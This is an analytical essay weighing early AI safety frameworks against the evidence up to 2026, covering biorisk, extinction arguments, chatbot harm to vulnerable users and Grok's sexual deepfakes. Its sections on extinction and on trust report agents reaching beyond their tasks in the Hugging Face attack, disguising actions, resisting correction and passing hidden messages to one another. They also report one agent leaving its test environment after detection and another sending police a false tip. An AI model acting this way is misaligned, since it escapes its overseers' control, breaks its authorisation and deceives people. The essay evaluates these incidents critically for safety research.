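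The trial counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a large practical advantage. It can't show what newer models do, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. It also tested beginners, so it doesn't measure how much the models might help a trained biologist. But companies had already tightened safeguards by then because they could not rule out such an advantage, and the best direct evidence so far suggests that their caution exceeded the danger at the time.

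### Extinction

No incident can test the claim that AI may cause human extinction. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, and surviving another year is almost as likely under a high estimate of the risk as under a low one. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and another puts it at 5%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026. The first gives humanity a 98.8% chance of surviving the next three years and the second gives it 99.8%, so surviving those years would barely favor the lower forecast.

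The argument for taking extinction seriously does contain intermediate claims that events can test:

- Capable models will seek access and resources that their tasks do not require. The Hugging Face attack supports this, although the agents mostly wanted these things in order to pass their test.
- Models will hide what they do from the people who oversee them. Here the support is partial. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records examined, all on a small scale. Their intended audience was an automated scorer, but human investigators read the same records.
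- Models will resist correction. Mythos 5's persistence is one example, and it concerned a single task rather than an attempt to avoid being switched off.
- The first serious failure may leave no chance to correct the mistake. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this claim, at least for models at their present level, because people discovered the failures, stopped them and changed their procedures.

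Bostrom's case for starting work decades early depends heavily on the last claim. The incidents that most support treating autonomy as a category of risk therefore weaken the most alarming theory about it. They also give reasons not to rely on learning from small failures. OpenAI staff had noticed agents leaving messages for one another in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that meant. They rebuilt the affected service, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another agent allegedly left its test environment and continued for two hours after the company's monitoring had detected it, according to IBTimes UK.

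### Two harms without a threshold

The first frameworks had no threshold for harm to vulnerable chatbot users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to suicide. California's attorney general then raised the safety of young users with Sam Altman and called the company's response encouraging (Insurance Journal, 2025). Florida sued in June 2026, and its allegations include driving vulnerable people to suicide (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These allegations do not establish how many deaths chatbots have caused.

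In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful, so the figures show how many people a bad answer could affect, not how many were harmed.

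OpenAI measured the quality of the answers too. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, it judged that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version it was replacing. It also added emotional reliance to its standard tests. The company was therefore paying attention to the problem, but it had not published a minimum score that a model had to reach before release.

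The community more clearly missed the risk of sexual deepfakes. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography, so the AI companies knew or could easily have known what people used the technology for. Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

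Grok's maker, xAI, had published a framework in August 2025 that covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it focused on weapons and cyberattacks. Few people would call xAI an effective altruist company, so it is hard to blame the safety community entirely for the omission. But xAI did follow the list of risks that its competitors had established.

| Risk | Threshold in the first frameworks? | Have models gained the ability? | Real-world cases? | Severe harm so far? |
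|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes, though not in the form first expected | Yes, mostly during developers' own tests | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a reported state campaign | None publicly known on the frameworks' scale |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Unproven; the mid-2025 trial found no clear gain for novices | None publicly known | No |
| Extinction | No, only indirectly | Events can test only intermediate claims | No | No |
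| Harm to vulnerable users | No | Yes | Yes, according to lawsuits | Deaths alleged; total unknown |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes in number of victims, though not by the frameworks' measures |

The number of victims so far heavily favours the critics. A defender can reply that the frameworks were meant for rare disasters, and that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 97% chance of not happening in three years. That reply is fair for biological weapons, but it doesn't explain why frequent harms on this scale should have no effect on whether a model is released. Grok's images show that a harm can reach millions of cases before anyone passes a law or wins a lawsuit.

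### How far to trust the score

After July 2026, AI companies were looking hard for agents that had broken the rules, so the run of disclosures that autumn can't show that such incidents were becoming more common. Most of the incidents in the Associated Press timeline happened before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July but came to light after it. Gemini's hacks date from May, for example, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. The disclosures may also be incomplete, since Google confirmed its three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had made public. California's allegations remain untested in court, and the figure counts losses of control, which may not have led to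 successful attacks.

Everyday harms raise the same problem. The estimate for Grok came from a group that campaigns against online abuse, which extrapolated it from a sample of 20,000 images. Nobody can tell from an image whether the person in it is real or consented. Harms that nobody campaigns about may be missing from both lists. No developer is known to have reviewed 141,000 hiring decisions for bias in response to an incident at a competitor.

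The investigators' own ties to the community are a further difficulty. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded, conducted the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. One of the METR investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. If members of the community are inclined to see incidents as rogue AI, these three might have been too.

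Wijk and colleagues were also under pressure to be lenient towards OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again affected their judgement during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Their account of the agents' motives would be more convincing if a team with no ties to OpenAI or the safety community had examined the same records.

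Most of the autonomy incidents also happened during testing, often with some safeguards switched off. Several arose from dangerous-capability evaluations, the community's preferred tool, so the community's search for the danger produced some of the evidence for it. This limits what the incidents show about products in ordinary use, though the victims were real organisations. Other incidents happened outside evaluations. OpenAI traces the forbidden messages to training runs in May. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating practice tasks on web pages, and the police site marked the tip as spam.

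People with no reason to help the safety community confirmed that the main events took place, which is the best answer to all these doubts. Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible and before OpenAI had said anything. Australia's prime minister disclosed the health portal breach and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* identifies the attorneys general as Republicans, members of President Trump's party.

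These witnesses confirm what happened more than why. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers but not the reasoning behind it, and the attorneys general relied largely on the companies' own disclosures. The Republican coalition blamed OpenAI's lack of oversight, much as California's Democratic attorney general did later. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The company and the officials pursuing it do agree, however, that AI agents now act beyond what their operators authorise.
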